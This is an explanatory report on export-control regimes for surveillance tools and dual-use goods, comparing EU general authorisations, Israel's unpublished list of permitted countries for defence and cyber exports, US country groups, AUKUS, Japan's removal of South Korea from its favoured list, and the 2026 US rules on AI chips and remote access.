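EU001 also lacks a human rights condition. Exporters may not use it for items they know are meant for weapons of mass destruction or the other military purposes that bar a national authorisation, but knowing that a police force plans to use an item to spy on journalists doesn't bar its use. Article 5, the EU's human rights catch-all, doesn't fill this gap because it applies only to unlisted items. Unlike EU005 to EU008, EU001 doesn't expressly forbid exports that the exporter knows the buyer will send on to a third country. An exporter who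 planned the onward shipment from the start would arguably not be exporting "to" an EU001 country, but if the buyer decides to resell later, only the buyer's own government can stop it.

Two of the narrower authorisations, EU003 and EU004, have a similar gap. They exclude nearly all software and technology and a long list of equipment, but they do not exclude phone interception equipment, internet surveillance systems or the hardware for hacking tools. Both allow exports to China, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and neither has a human rights condition.

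Under EU004, a company could take a phone interception system and the software needed to demonstrate it to a trade fair in the Emirates, as long as it brought the system back within 120 days. It could not sell the system there or demonstrate it privately. It would need a licence to deliver one to any customer it met, so the authority would review the sale but not the marketing that led to it.

EU003 is less risky because the repaired equipment may go only to the original user, and only if the first export was made under a licence or a Union authorisation. If the government has since revoked that permission, the exporter can't return the equipment under EU003.

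EU008 excludes surveillance tools through a general condition instead of a list of entries. An exporter can't use the authorisation for a product that also falls under any control list entry EU008 doesn't cover. A spyware toolkit with encryption still falls under 4D004, so adding encryption doesn't make it eligible. US regulators had to amend License Exception ENC in May 2022 to close a loophole of this kind.

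### Article 5 and unlisted tools

A company needs no authorisation to export surveillance software that no list entry describes, unless the authority requires one under Article 5, the human rights catch-all, after officials warn the exporter or the exporter discovers the risk itself. In that case, the exporter would need an individual or global licence, because the Union general authorisations cover only listed items.

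The exporter first has to work out whether its product is a cyber-surveillance item. The definition covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so it would exclude a phone company's billing program, even if the police could learn a good deal from its records. The exporter then has to find out who will use the product and for what. If it sells through a distributor, it has to identify the agency that will operate the product and look at how that agency has treated dissidents or journalists.

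Article 5 refers to an exporter's "due diligence findings" without specifying what due diligence must include. The Commission tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with guidelines for screening a transaction step by step, but they are a recommendation and don't bind exporters. A company that checks very little may never become "aware" of anything it has to report.

Member states can lower this threshold by requiring a licence whenever the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Nine member states and part of Belgium had done so by May 2026, according to a notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The nine are Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Spain had not.

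Suppose an Italian company and a German company each have good reason to suspect, but do not know, that an interior ministry wants their unlisted software for repression. The Italian company must apply for a licence, while the German company must apply only if its authority has contacted it or it learns that its suspicion is correct.

A member state that imposes a licence requirement under Article 5 must inform the others, unless it considers the information too sensitive to share. The others have 30 working days to review the information and can extend this period by up to 30 more. If all member states agree that essentially identical exports should need a licence, the Commission publishes the item and, where appropriate, the destinations. For exporters, this is close to a new entry on the control list, but any one member state can prevent publication by not agreeing.

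### What the 2024 figures count

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in June, lists 133,470 authorisations and notifications for 2024, worth €77.6 billion in total.

| Route | Number | Value | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union general authorisations | 89,388 | €9 billion | 12% |
| National general authorisations | 23,406 | €1 billion | about 1% |
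| Individual licences | 18,549 | €24 billion | 31% |
| Global licences | at most 2,127 | €36.5 billion | 47% |

The 2,127 is the total minus the other three routes, and it may include some smaller categories. Even so, global licences must have averaged at least €17 million each, compared with about €100,000 for each recorded use of a Union general authorisation. The comparison is rough because the table mixes decisions with uses. One global licence can cover hundreds of shipments over two years, and its value is often the exporter's advance estimate.

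EU001 accounted for 99 per cent of the recorded uses of Union general authorisations, by both number and value. Member states report these uses voluntarily and not all 27 do, so the true number of uses is probably higher. 12,093 exporters had registered for or notified use of a Union authorisation. National authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits of dual-use exporters in 2024. Even if each audit had covered a different one of these companies, only about one in nine would have been audited. Audits are one of the few ways to find out whether a company that never applies for anything is following the rules.

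Member states refused 487 transactions, worth €0.2 billion. The Commission describes this as 0.01 per cent of the EU's exports of goods, but most of those exports never needed a licence. Member states refused about one transaction for every 38 individual licences they granted.

The Commission reports cyber-surveillance items separately, so neither the 133,470 nor the 487 includes them. Member states received 320 applications to export such items to 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for telecoms interception systems, 46 for communications monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. Mulassano points out in *Dual-use goods* that none were for forensic or investigative tools. If each application falls under only one heading, 23 remain, so at most 23 can have concerned the unlisted items that Article 5 covers.

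The authorities granted 293 authorisations and refused 13, and the Commission doesn't explain what happened to the other 14 applications. Exporters may have withdrawn some, and officials may not have decided others by the end of the year. Some of the 293 authorisations may also have come from applications made in 2023. About 4 per cent of the 306 decisions were refusals, down from nearly 6 per cent in 2023, when the authorities approved 330 applications and refused 20. With numbers this small, a handful of cases could account for the change.

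Companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to refuse, and buyers with bad reputations may go to suppliers outside the EU, so the 96 per cent approval rate doesn't show that officials are lenient. It also doesn't show that the system works, because outsiders can't tell whether the 293 approvals went to careful police forces or abusive ones. The Commission's charts sort applications by destination but not refusals, and they don't identify the agencies that received the equipment.

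The Commission's report also does not show how many interception systems or hacking tools European companies exported to the ten partner countries under EU001 in 2024. Its section on general authorisations excludes cyber-surveillance items, and its section on cyber-surveillance counts applications, which companies do not need to make under EU001.

### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission proposed an early evaluation of the regulation in January 2024 and announced in June 2026 that it had launched one. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), the aim is to find shortcomings in the current system and ways to improve it. The Commission planned to open a public consultation in the first half of July, with separate consultations for specialists such as national authorities, companies and universities.

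The Commission could change what EU001 covers without waiting for the evaluation. Article 17 allows it to remove items from any Union general authorisation by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. It could use this power to exclude from EU001 the five surveillance entries that EU007 already excludes. Exporters would then have to apply before sending phone interception equipment to the British or Canadian police, and those applications would appear in the yearly figures.

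## How does Israel's unpublished list of permitted countries work?

According to the lawyer Gil Rosen, Israel's Ministry of Defense provides its list of "permitted countries" only to businesses registered with the ministry as exporters. The list is longer than the EU's list of favoured countries, which is published in the EU regulation.

Israeli law requires a marketing licence and then an export licence for most defence sales. When the customer is in a country on the unpublished list, the exporter can skip the marketing licence for certain products but still needs the export licence. Newspapers have often overstated the list's effect by describing it as the list of countries to which Israeli companies may sell.

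### Two licences for one sale

The system dates from 2006 and 2007, when the government set up the Defense Export Control Agency (DECA) inside the ministry, and the Knesset (Israel's parliament) passed a new export law. Defense News reported that the aim was largely to calm US fears about Israeli transfers to China and other potentially hostile buyers.

The law covers military equipment, and dual-use items when they are meant for a defence use. It also covers spyware. In a statement that Israel National News published in December 2021, the ministry said that it controls cyber exports under its munitions order, whereas the EU and the United States treat hacking tools as dual-use items. ("Cyber products", in Israeli usage, include phone-monitoring systems as well as defensive software.)

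According to the law firm Goldfarb, an exporter must join DECA's register and register its product before it can get either licence. It then needs a marketing licence to promote a sale. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007, English translation) defines marketing as any activity aimed at promoting a defence export, spoken or written, in Israel or abroad, even if no sale follows.

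DECA reads this definition broadly. Its booklet of enforcement cases, *אכיפה בחשיפה* (2019), describes an exporter that broke the rules by exchanging emails with a customer about a product, its likely cost and a timetable. The 2024 edition warns that a price quote counts as marketing even if the customer asked for it. An exporter that markets without a licence risks a fine of 6.78 million shekels, and the people responsible risk three years in prison.

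The foreign ministry has more influence over marketing licences than over export licences. An advisory committee makes recommendations on marketing licences. Its members include two foreign ministry employees, defence officials and staff from bodies such as the army, the police and the Mossad. If the committee disregards a foreign ministry objection, the dispute goes to senior officials of the foreign and defence ministries and, if they cannot agree, to a subcommittee of ministers. For export licences, the law only requires DECA to consult the foreign ministry beforehand.

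A marketing licence does not guarantee an export licence for the same deal. DECA can approve the sales pitch and still refuse the sale.

### What the exemption removes

The law lets DECA exempt types of marketing through regulations. The main exemption covers products that DECA has registered and left unclassified, unless they are on a separate list of exclusions. The exporter can approach a customer in a permitted country about these products without asking DECA, and applies only for the export licence. DECA calls this single-stage licensing.

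An "unclassified" product is not secret, but it can still be harmful. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense exporters can now market unclassified products to 100 states* (2014) listed assault rifles and ammunition among the unclassified products.

Exporters have misunderstood the exemption too. In one case from the 2024 booklet, a company shipped equipment without a licence because DECA had labelled it an "exempt product". The company thought this meant exempt from control, but it meant only that the company needed no marketing licence for permitted countries. Another company applied to export an exempt product to a systems integrator in a permitted country. DECA replied that the company should have obtained a marketing licence, because an integrator builds other companies' products into its own and is not the end user.

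An exporter can also temporarily take an unclassified product to a permitted country for a demonstration without an export licence. Under the terms in the 2019 booklet, the exporter may take no more than 50 identical items and must bring them back within 90 days, and the exemption excludes firearms and some missile equipment.

For an ordinary sale, the exemption saves time. A marketing licence took an average of 120 days in 2017, according to Globes' *Israel's Defense Ministry to ease export restrictions*. Daniel Reisner, a lawyer for many Israeli cyber companies, told Reuters that the exemption could shorten approval by up to four months and had been "a huge help".

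The government loses the chance to object before a company and a foreign agency have agreed on terms. Racheli Chen, DECA's director, advised exporters in 2017 to make their contracts conditional on an export licence, so that customers could not sue if DECA refused. DECA can still legally refuse at that point, but the exporter would lose a signed contract, and the refusal may offend a foreign government that expected delivery.

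The government may also know little about what exempt companies are marketing. The law allows DECA to demand yearly reports from them on where they market, to whom and for what use, but both booklets mark this reporting duty as not yet in operation. DECA says it audits exporters about 100 times a year. There were about 1,300 exporters in 2026, so auditing each of them once would take about 13 years at that rate.

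### The general list, 2014 to 2018

The ministry announced in March 2014 that companies could market unclassified products to about 100 countries without a licence. The Jerusalem Post first reported that they could also sell there freely, but later corrected this. Dubi Lavi, then head of export control, promised stricter enforcement when he presented the exemption. Jewish Business News (2014) reported that he planned more frequent factory inspections.

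The list had "some 98" countries in September 2016, when a ministry spokeswoman declined to identify them to Defense News. In October 2017 DECA announced it would expand the list to 102.

The more important change in 2017 was to the list of excluded products. Until then, most cyber products had been on it, so a company needed a marketing licence for them even in a permitted country. iHLS's *Substantial Concessions in Israel’s Defense Export Contorls* reported that DECA would take most unclassified cyber products off the list, along with night-vision equipment and satellite products. DECA supervised 73 cyber products at the time and classified only 16 of them, so as many as 57 could qualify. Globes wrote that all the products involved were defensive, which is hard to reconcile with its own report that they included systems for monitoring smartphones and collecting information from them.

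Chen justified the change by saying that refusals had been "negligible" compared with the deals that DECA eventually approved. But in 2013 the ministry had rejected 8 per cent of more than 27,000 marketing applications, or over 2,000. Chen may have meant only the unclassified products, or only deals that had reached the export stage. If she meant all marketing applications, either the refusal rate had fallen sharply in four years or she considered 8 per cent negligible.

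The ministry confirmed to Reuters in 2019 that the easing had taken effect about a year earlier (*Israel Eases Rules on Cyber Weapons Exports Despite Criticism*, carried by The Algemeiner). It said that an exemption depended on the product's security classification and the ministry's assessment of the country, and that companies still needed an export licence.

It is less clear how much marketing became legal outside the permitted countries. Globes' *Israel's Defense Ministry eases arms export rules*, from October 2018, reported that companies could discuss unclassified products and offer prices almost anywhere except Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Iran, as long as they signed nothing binding. The later booklets are stricter. The 2019 edition describes an exporter that had to attend a hearing for giving a presentation in an unlisted country without a marketing licence, even though an Israeli ministry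 had invited it. The product may have been classified, or the presentation may have predated the rule change. But an exporter that relied on the newspaper's account alone would take a considerable risk.

| Date of report | General list | Cyber products |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | About 100 countries | No separate figure |
| September 2016 | Some 98 | No separate figure |
| October 2017 | 102 announced | Ministry plans to exempt most unclassified ones |
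| October 2018 | 102 | Exemption covers cyber systems in the same 102 countries |
| November 2021 | No change reported | 37 |
| By April 2025 | 110 | No new figure |
| August 2026 | Expansion planned for a later stage | No new figure |

### What did the cut to 37 countries mean?

In November 2021 the business newspaper Calcalist obtained an updated list. Orbach (2021), in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*, reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries approved for cyber products from 102 to 37 at the beginning of the month. The US blacklisted NSO Group that same month, but Orbach could not establish whether the ministry had acted because it knew the blacklisting was coming.

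The 37 countries were India, South Korea, the ten countries on the EU's main favoured-country list, and every EU member except Hungary and Poland. The list no longer included Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, all reported buyers of NSO's spyware.

The old figure of 102 matches the number of countries on the general list in 2018, when the ministry extended that list to cyber products. The ministry therefore seems to have created a separate, shorter list for cyber products and left the general list alone, which would explain why a later report put the number of permitted countries at 110. This is an inference from the numbers, because the ministry did not explain the change.

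Much of the press treated the 37 countries as the only ones to which Israeli companies could sell. Orbach described them as the countries to which companies "are permitted to sell". Israel Hayom's *Israel to limit sale of cyber technology to dozens of countries* (2021) called some cyber exports to Morocco, Mexico and others "banned". The Jerusalem Post (2021) wrote of "eligible client states".

The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* carries a correction saying that companies could still sell outside the 37 countries with a special permit. This fits the law much better, because the law does not limit licences to listed countries. The list exists to waive one kind of licence, the marketing licence. If a country leaves the list, exporters must again apply for one before they approach customers there.

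The ministry's treatment of other unlisted countries supports this reading. In *The ban on Israeli arms exports to Ukraine and Russia*, Shimon Aviran (2022), a former senior legal adviser at the ministry, explained that neither Ukraine nor Russia was on the list even in peacetime, but that the ministry had issued marketing licences for both under very strict conditions. It issued none for Belarus, he wrote. Exporters to an unlisted country may therefore face more scrutiny or have no chance of a licence, and the list does not show which.

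Exporters needed an export licence even for the 37 countries, so The Record's corrected article still overstated the exemption when it said that they could "freely sell" hacking tools there. The ministry told Calcalist that it approved cyber exports only to governmental organisations, for fighting crime and terrorism. The exemption did not cover classified products in any country, and some of the most powerful spyware may well be classified.

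So the cut did not ban sales to the other 65 countries, though it could still have had the effect of a ban if DECA refused every application. Aviran's examples concern defence equipment in general and don't show whether DECA licensed spyware for Morocco or Saudi Arabia after November 2021.

### The end-use certificate of December 2021

A few weeks later, on 6 December 2021, DECA announced a new version of the certificate that a government must sign when it buys an Israeli cyber or intelligence system. Kogosowski (2021), in *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*, reported that DECA would not issue an export licence without the signature. Every sale needs an export licence, so the certificate applies to permitted countries too.

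In the certificate, the buyer promises to use the system only to investigate and prevent terrorism and serious crime. According to Israel Hayom (2021), the certificate describes terrorist acts in detail, such as attacking people and seizing aircraft, and defines serious crimes as those that carry a prison sentence of six years or more. The ministry said it had sharpened these definitions to prevent "the blurring of boundaries". The certificate also prohibits the buyer from breaking its own privacy laws or targeting people for their political affiliation.

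Forrester (2021) quotes an appendix under which expressing an opinion or criticism of the state does not "in and of itself" make someone a legitimate target. This rules out targeting people merely for peaceful opposition, which many authoritarian governments treat as a crime. But because of the words "in and of itself", a government could still say that it was investigating a critic for fraud or incitement. The six-year threshold gives little protection if the buyer's own law sets the sentence, because a legislature can make almost anything punishable by six years. The privacy rule is similarly weak in a country whose privacy laws exempt the security services.

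DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reported that Israel could revoke a buyer's licence and shut the system down if the buyer broke its promise. This is a stronger sanction than most arms exporters have, because spyware, unlike a rifle, often depends on its maker for updates. However, Israel would first have to learn of the abuse, and targets of covert surveillance rarely know about it. Israeli officials would also have to decide whether to embarrass the government bound by the certificate, which may be an important partner.

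### How does a country qualify?

Calcalist's *Israel to relax arms export rules amid surging global demand* gives the fullest account of the criteria and puts the general list at 110 countries by April 2025. Israeli defence officials told the newspaper that these countries have stable regimes, do not violate human rights and lack strong ties with countries hostile to Israel. Officials must also have a high level of trust in the country's oversight bodies, to reduce the risk that sensitive technology reaches third parties.

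Two of these criteria concern Israel's own security, and a country could meet both while its police spied on journalists. The human rights criterion is supposed to exclude such a country. Few governments have a clean record, yet the list includes more than half the countries in the world, so officials presumably exclude only those whose violations they consider serious enough. The cut in 2021 suggests that they set a higher standard for cyber products than for helmets or rifles, which is sensible if the main danger is what a government does to its own citizens.

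Chen defended the list mainly on commercial grounds. She told Calcalist that it should serve as a "business anchor" for exporters, who may spend years cultivating customers and don't want a policy change to interrupt them. DECA therefore chooses countries where it expects no dramatic changes in the coming years. She said it sometimes has to update the list after a coup or blatant human rights violations.

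Predictability helps companies decide where to open an office. It also gives DECA a reason to keep a country on the list as its record worsens, because a gradual decline may never produce the kind of incident that Chen described. The sudden removal of 65 countries from the cyber exemption gave exporters little predictability either. Smaller, more frequent revisions might have been easier for exporters to plan around and kept the list closer to countries' actual records.

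Chen also said that DECA was shifting most of its oversight from marketing to the export licence. An export review can be better informed because the official knows the customer, the quantity and the agreed use, which a company may not know when it first shows a product at a trade fair. But it is the only review for an exempt product, and it comes when the exporter and customer have most to lose from a refusal.

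### The Shani committee

The ministry wants to rely on this approach more widely. A committee led by Udi Shani, a former director general of the ministry, recommended ways to increase defence exports. *Israel opens defense export floodgates* (Shoval, 2025) names Dubi Lavi, who had announced the 2014 exemption, as a member. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025), the current director general approved most of the recommendations in November 2025 and planned to submit them to the defence minister for final approval.

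The committee wanted a significantly longer list of permitted countries and fewer excluded products. It also proposed extending the marketing exemption, which had applied only to unclassified products, to some classified products for a defined group of countries. This would require new legislation. English-language accounts translate the classification level of these products as "confidential", "restricted" or "reserved".

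The ministry gave mostly economic and military reasons. It expected exports to pay for new weapons, strengthen the defence industry and bring in revenue at a time when the army had to refill its stockpiles. It promised more enforcement in return, as it had in 2014 and 2016.

The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee approved the first stage of the reform on 3 August 2026, according to *Israel Streamlines Defence Export Licensing Reform* (2026). This stage shortened the time limits for registering exporters and issuing marketing licences, introduced digital procedures, and added a standard product document to the regulations, but it did not add countries to the list. Calcalist's *Israel moves to accelerate defense exports as global arms competition intensifies* reported that the ministry expected the standard product document to allow broader exemptions in the next stage.

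Marketing licences had already become less common. The Jerusalem Post reported on 25 November 2026, in *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year*, that the ministry had processed about 16,000 applications for them since January. Companies were submitting more than 35,000 a year in 2017. The exemptions probably account for much of the fall, although DECA also planned in 2016 to extend marketing licences from three years to four, which would reduce renewals.

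About 44 per cent of the 2026 applications, or some 7,000, concerned European countries. Even the short cyber list included most of Europe, so many of these applications were presumably for classified or excluded products. The Shani committee's proposals for such products could therefore reduce the number of applications more than adding countries would.

### What does secrecy hide?

Outsiders cannot compare the general list with the criteria for it. If a government on the list jails its opponents, they cannot ask why it still qualifies or notice if DECA quietly removes it. Researchers also cannot find out whether misuse of Israeli products is more common in permitted countries than elsewhere. The public knows the 37 names on the cyber list only because someone gave them to a newspaper, and the list may have changed since.

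Critics have complained about this secrecy for years. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told Reuters that Israel's controls were "shrouded in secrecy". Campaigners have taken the ministry to the High Court over alleged exports to abusive governments, and Globes noted that the ministry still refused to disclose the permitted countries. DECA publishes the general considerations behind its policy, including human rights, but these don't show how officials treat a particular country.

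When Calcalist asked about the cut in 2021, the ministry replied, "The State of Israel doesn't specify its policy for supervising defense exports." It also said that it constantly reassesses that policy and takes action if a buyer breaks its commitments. The ministry gave no reason in its reply for keeping the list secret.

Israel most likely keeps the list unpublished for diplomatic reasons. If it named the 110 permitted countries, roughly 80 other governments would learn that Israel does not trust them, and Israel may be trying to build ties with some of them. Isaac Ben Israel, a Tel Aviv University professor and the chairman of Israel's space agency, told Reuters that technology sales were "a legitimate tool in diplomacy" with neighbours that had shunned formal relations. Such a neighbour might not want it known that it buys from Israel, although being listed would show only that Israeli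 companies may market there.

Keeping the list secret can do little to protect military information, because about 1,300 exporters can learn which countries are on it. A foreign intelligence service could probably get a copy fairly easily. The secrecy mainly keeps the list from journalists, researchers and the citizens of the countries concerned.

The reform may change this. *Winds of Change at the Defense Export Control Agency* (2025), by the law firm Herzog, lists "disclosure of Israel's defense export policy" among the measures that DECA presented to exporters. It does not specify whether this means publishing the list of permitted countries or giving more guidance to the companies that already have it.

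## What puts a country on a favoured list, and what takes it off?

Israeli officials say they favour stable countries that respect human rights and have no strong ties to Israel's enemies. The United States keeps several lists, and a country can get onto one by being a military partner and onto another by copying an American export control. A country can also lose easy access to AI chips because smugglers operate there. Japan took South Korea off its list during a dispute over wartime labour.

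### Alliance and membership of control regimes

The Bureau of Industry and Security puts friendly countries in Country Group A and risky ones in Groups D and E. Groups A:1 to A:4 correspond to four international bodies that agree on controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

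Groups A:5 and A:6 matter more to exporters, because they determine which countries can receive goods under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). A:5 has about three dozen countries, mostly NATO members and other allies. A:6 is smaller and qualifies for fewer items. It includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan. The Bureau created STA for destinations with a relatively low risk of unauthorised use, according to Justia's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011). STA covers many items that would otherwise need a licence for national security, nuclear or crime control reasons, but not covert listening devices.

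An exporter using STA doesn't apply for anything, but the buyer must sign a statement before the goods leave. Suppose a US company sells aircraft parts to a Polish manufacturer. The company tells the manufacturer how the US list classifies the parts, and the manufacturer signs a statement based on the Bureau's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*. The manufacturer confirms that it knows the parts are coming under STA and that it can't re-export them under certain other US permissions. It also agrees to get a similar statement from the next recipient if it passes the parts on under STA, and to show its records to the US government on request.

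The Bureau's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization STA FAQs* explain that if a defence contractor in an A:5 country receives military parts and hands them to that country's armed forces, the armed forces don't have to sign anything, because that handover needs no US permission.

Membership of a control regime does not guarantee a place in Group A. According to footnotes in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Bureau leaves Russia out of the Wassenaar, missile and nuclear groups, and China and Belarus out of the nuclear group, although these countries belong to the corresponding regimes. A country can also reach A:5 without belonging to every regime. The United States moved India there in 2018 while China was blocking India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

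A place can also lose its status for political reasons. Hong Kong was in A:6 until 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on it. The Commerce Department then ended Hong Kong's separate treatment, citing the risk that sensitive technology would reach the Chinese army or security services.

The United Arab Emirates shows that a military partnership can help put a country on a favoured list even if it is in none of the regime groups. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau added it to A:5 and removed it from D:3 and D:4, the groups for chemical, biological and missile concerns. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the US military operation Epic Fury, and its commitment to preventing diversion. In the Federal Register notice, the Bureau also praised Emirati export controls and mentioned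 more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, but did not mention human rights.

The Bureau combined the UAE's country listing with a named-party exemption, so exporters can use STA only if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list covers government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also names eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, whose Emirati subsidiaries qualify too. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, may receive advanced chips without a licence but may not use STA. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

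Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Bureau says it considers a company's compliance record. In *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs objected to press reports that the rule had made military goods and chips licence-free for the whole country.

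The named list does not limit License Exception ACE, the general authorisation for hacking tools and internet surveillance systems. The notice confirms that more of ACE became available when the Emirates left D:3 and D:4. The country is now outside Groups D and E, so its government can receive anything that ACE covers. A US company that needed a licence in June to sell a penetration-testing tool to an Emirati ministry could use ACE in August, provided it had no reason to know that the ministry would use the tool to break into systems without permission. Israel, by contrast, dropped the Emirates from its cyber list in 2021.

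### Matching controls

A country's eligibility for License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) depends on its own export law, not its alliances. The Bureau created the exception in September 2024, when it added controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items that the Wassenaar members had not agreed to list. If Japan already requires a licence to export a certain quantum computer, requiring an American licence to send one to Japan adds little, because Japanese officials will review any onward sale.

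Countries qualify item by item, depending on what their laws control. A country may qualify for quantum computers but not for a particular chipmaking tool. Japan, Italy and the United Kingdom were among the first to qualify. Although South Korea is a treaty ally in A:5, it was not among them, apparently because it had not yet adopted matching controls.

The Bureau lists the eligible countries and items in a table on its website, and the regulation refers exporters to that table. The Bureau can therefore add or remove a country by editing the page, without issuing a new rule. This lets companies benefit soon after a partner government changes its law. But an exporter has to check the page before each shipment, and would be wise to save a copy in case it later has to prove that the country was eligible that day.

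### Treaty-like trust between AUKUS partners

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, initially to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The partners also wanted to develop other military technology together, but American arms export rules required licences to share much of it. The State Department runs those rules separately from the Commerce Department's dual-use controls.

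In December 2023 Congress allowed an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom if the State Department certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The department did not certify them at its first review in April 2024. Australia had just passed a law that made it an offence to give controlled military technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the US rule on deemed exports. The department certified both countries that August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

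Even then, the exemption covered only vetted recipients. A British or Australian company must enrol as an authorised user, the American exporter must be registered with the State Department, and the transfer must stay within the three countries. An enrolled engineering firm in Bristol could receive drawings for an armoured vehicle without a licence, but sending them to its unenrolled subcontractor would still require one.

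Some items still need a licence whoever receives them. The State Department put these on an Excluded Technologies List, which includes certain missile, stealth and countermeasure technology. Critics of the exemption thought the list kept too much of the most useful technology under licence. Their complaint is fair, since the partnership is meant to share advanced weapons, but these items would also do the most harm if an authorised user lost control of them.

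In April 2024 the Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for exports of dual-use items to Australia and the United Kingdom, giving them nearly the same treatment as Canada. It did not require buyers to enrol.

### A diplomatic dispute

In 2019 Japan's list of favoured countries had 27 members, and South Korea was the only one in Asia. Japanese exporters could supply these countries under broad licences valid for up to three years, and most of Japan's catch-all control did not apply to these exports.

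On 1 July that year Japan's trade ministry announced that it would require individual licences for three chemicals used by South Korean chipmakers, and proposed taking South Korea off the list. It said that South Korea's catch-all control for conventional weapons was inadequate and that the two governments had not held proper talks on export controls for about three years. It also referred to inappropriate exports but did not publish details.

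South Korea saw this as retaliation for a late 2018 decision by its Supreme Court, which had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan denied retaliating, but its ministry had mentioned the labour dispute when it explained why it no longer trusted South Korea.

Japan invited public comments and received more than 40,000, most of them supportive. The cabinet approved South Korea's removal on 2 August, and it took effect on 28 August, about eight weeks after the announcement. South Korea took Japan off its own list in September and complained to the World Trade Organization.

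South Korea belonged to all four control regimes throughout the dispute. In 2020 it strengthened its law on conventional weapons, addressing Japan's most specific complaint, but Japan did not put it back on the list. In March 2023 South Korea proposed that a Korean foundation pay the compensation. Japan lifted the restrictions on the three chemicals that month, South Korea withdrew its trade complaint, and Japan put South Korea back on the list in July.

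According to the Japanese ministry, talks in which it examined South Korea's export controls led to the country's return to the list. The talks did take place, and South Korean law did have a weakness. But South Korea waited three years after fixing the law and only about four months after proposing to settle the compensation dispute, so the dispute probably mattered more.

### Diversion risk and AI chips

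From January 2025, US regulations required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but from May the Bureau enforced this only for certain destinations and companies. According to the Federal Register notice on the Emirates, these were countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed (D:5) country such as China, wherever they operated. A Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

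The Bureau ended this on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also repealed the dormant US control on model weights. The rule now requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It describes the risk of diversion in these countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. Singapore was in Group A:6 at the time, so the United States considered it safe enough for some sensitive items but not for these chips.

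The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that the company channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found unused server racks without their chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

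The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports, adding chip controls or lowering a country's status in the US export control system, and may blacklist the foreign companies involved. A country could therefore lose its place in a favoured group because of what companies on its territory do with chips.

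### Two exclusions from the chip rule

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Bureau has posted the reporting instructions online and warns that they may change.

Under this headquarters test, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one to get the same chips. The Bureau presumably expects American companies to be easier to investigate and punish. The test also gives them a commercial advantage, because some customers may prefer a supplier that doesn't have to wait for a licence.

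The other exclusion concerns a new worldwide control on data centres. Until November, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them abroad. The Bureau had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

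An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators have to add up the computing power of linked data centres, so they can't avoid the control by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.

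A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. One that already served them before the rule must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. So an American company in Johor can't freely rent large numbers of chips to Chinese customers, even though it didn't need a licence under the five-country requirement.

The data-centre control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or chooses videos on a social network. The Bureau excludes them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models that could help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. It is mainly worried about Chinese companies training and running such models.

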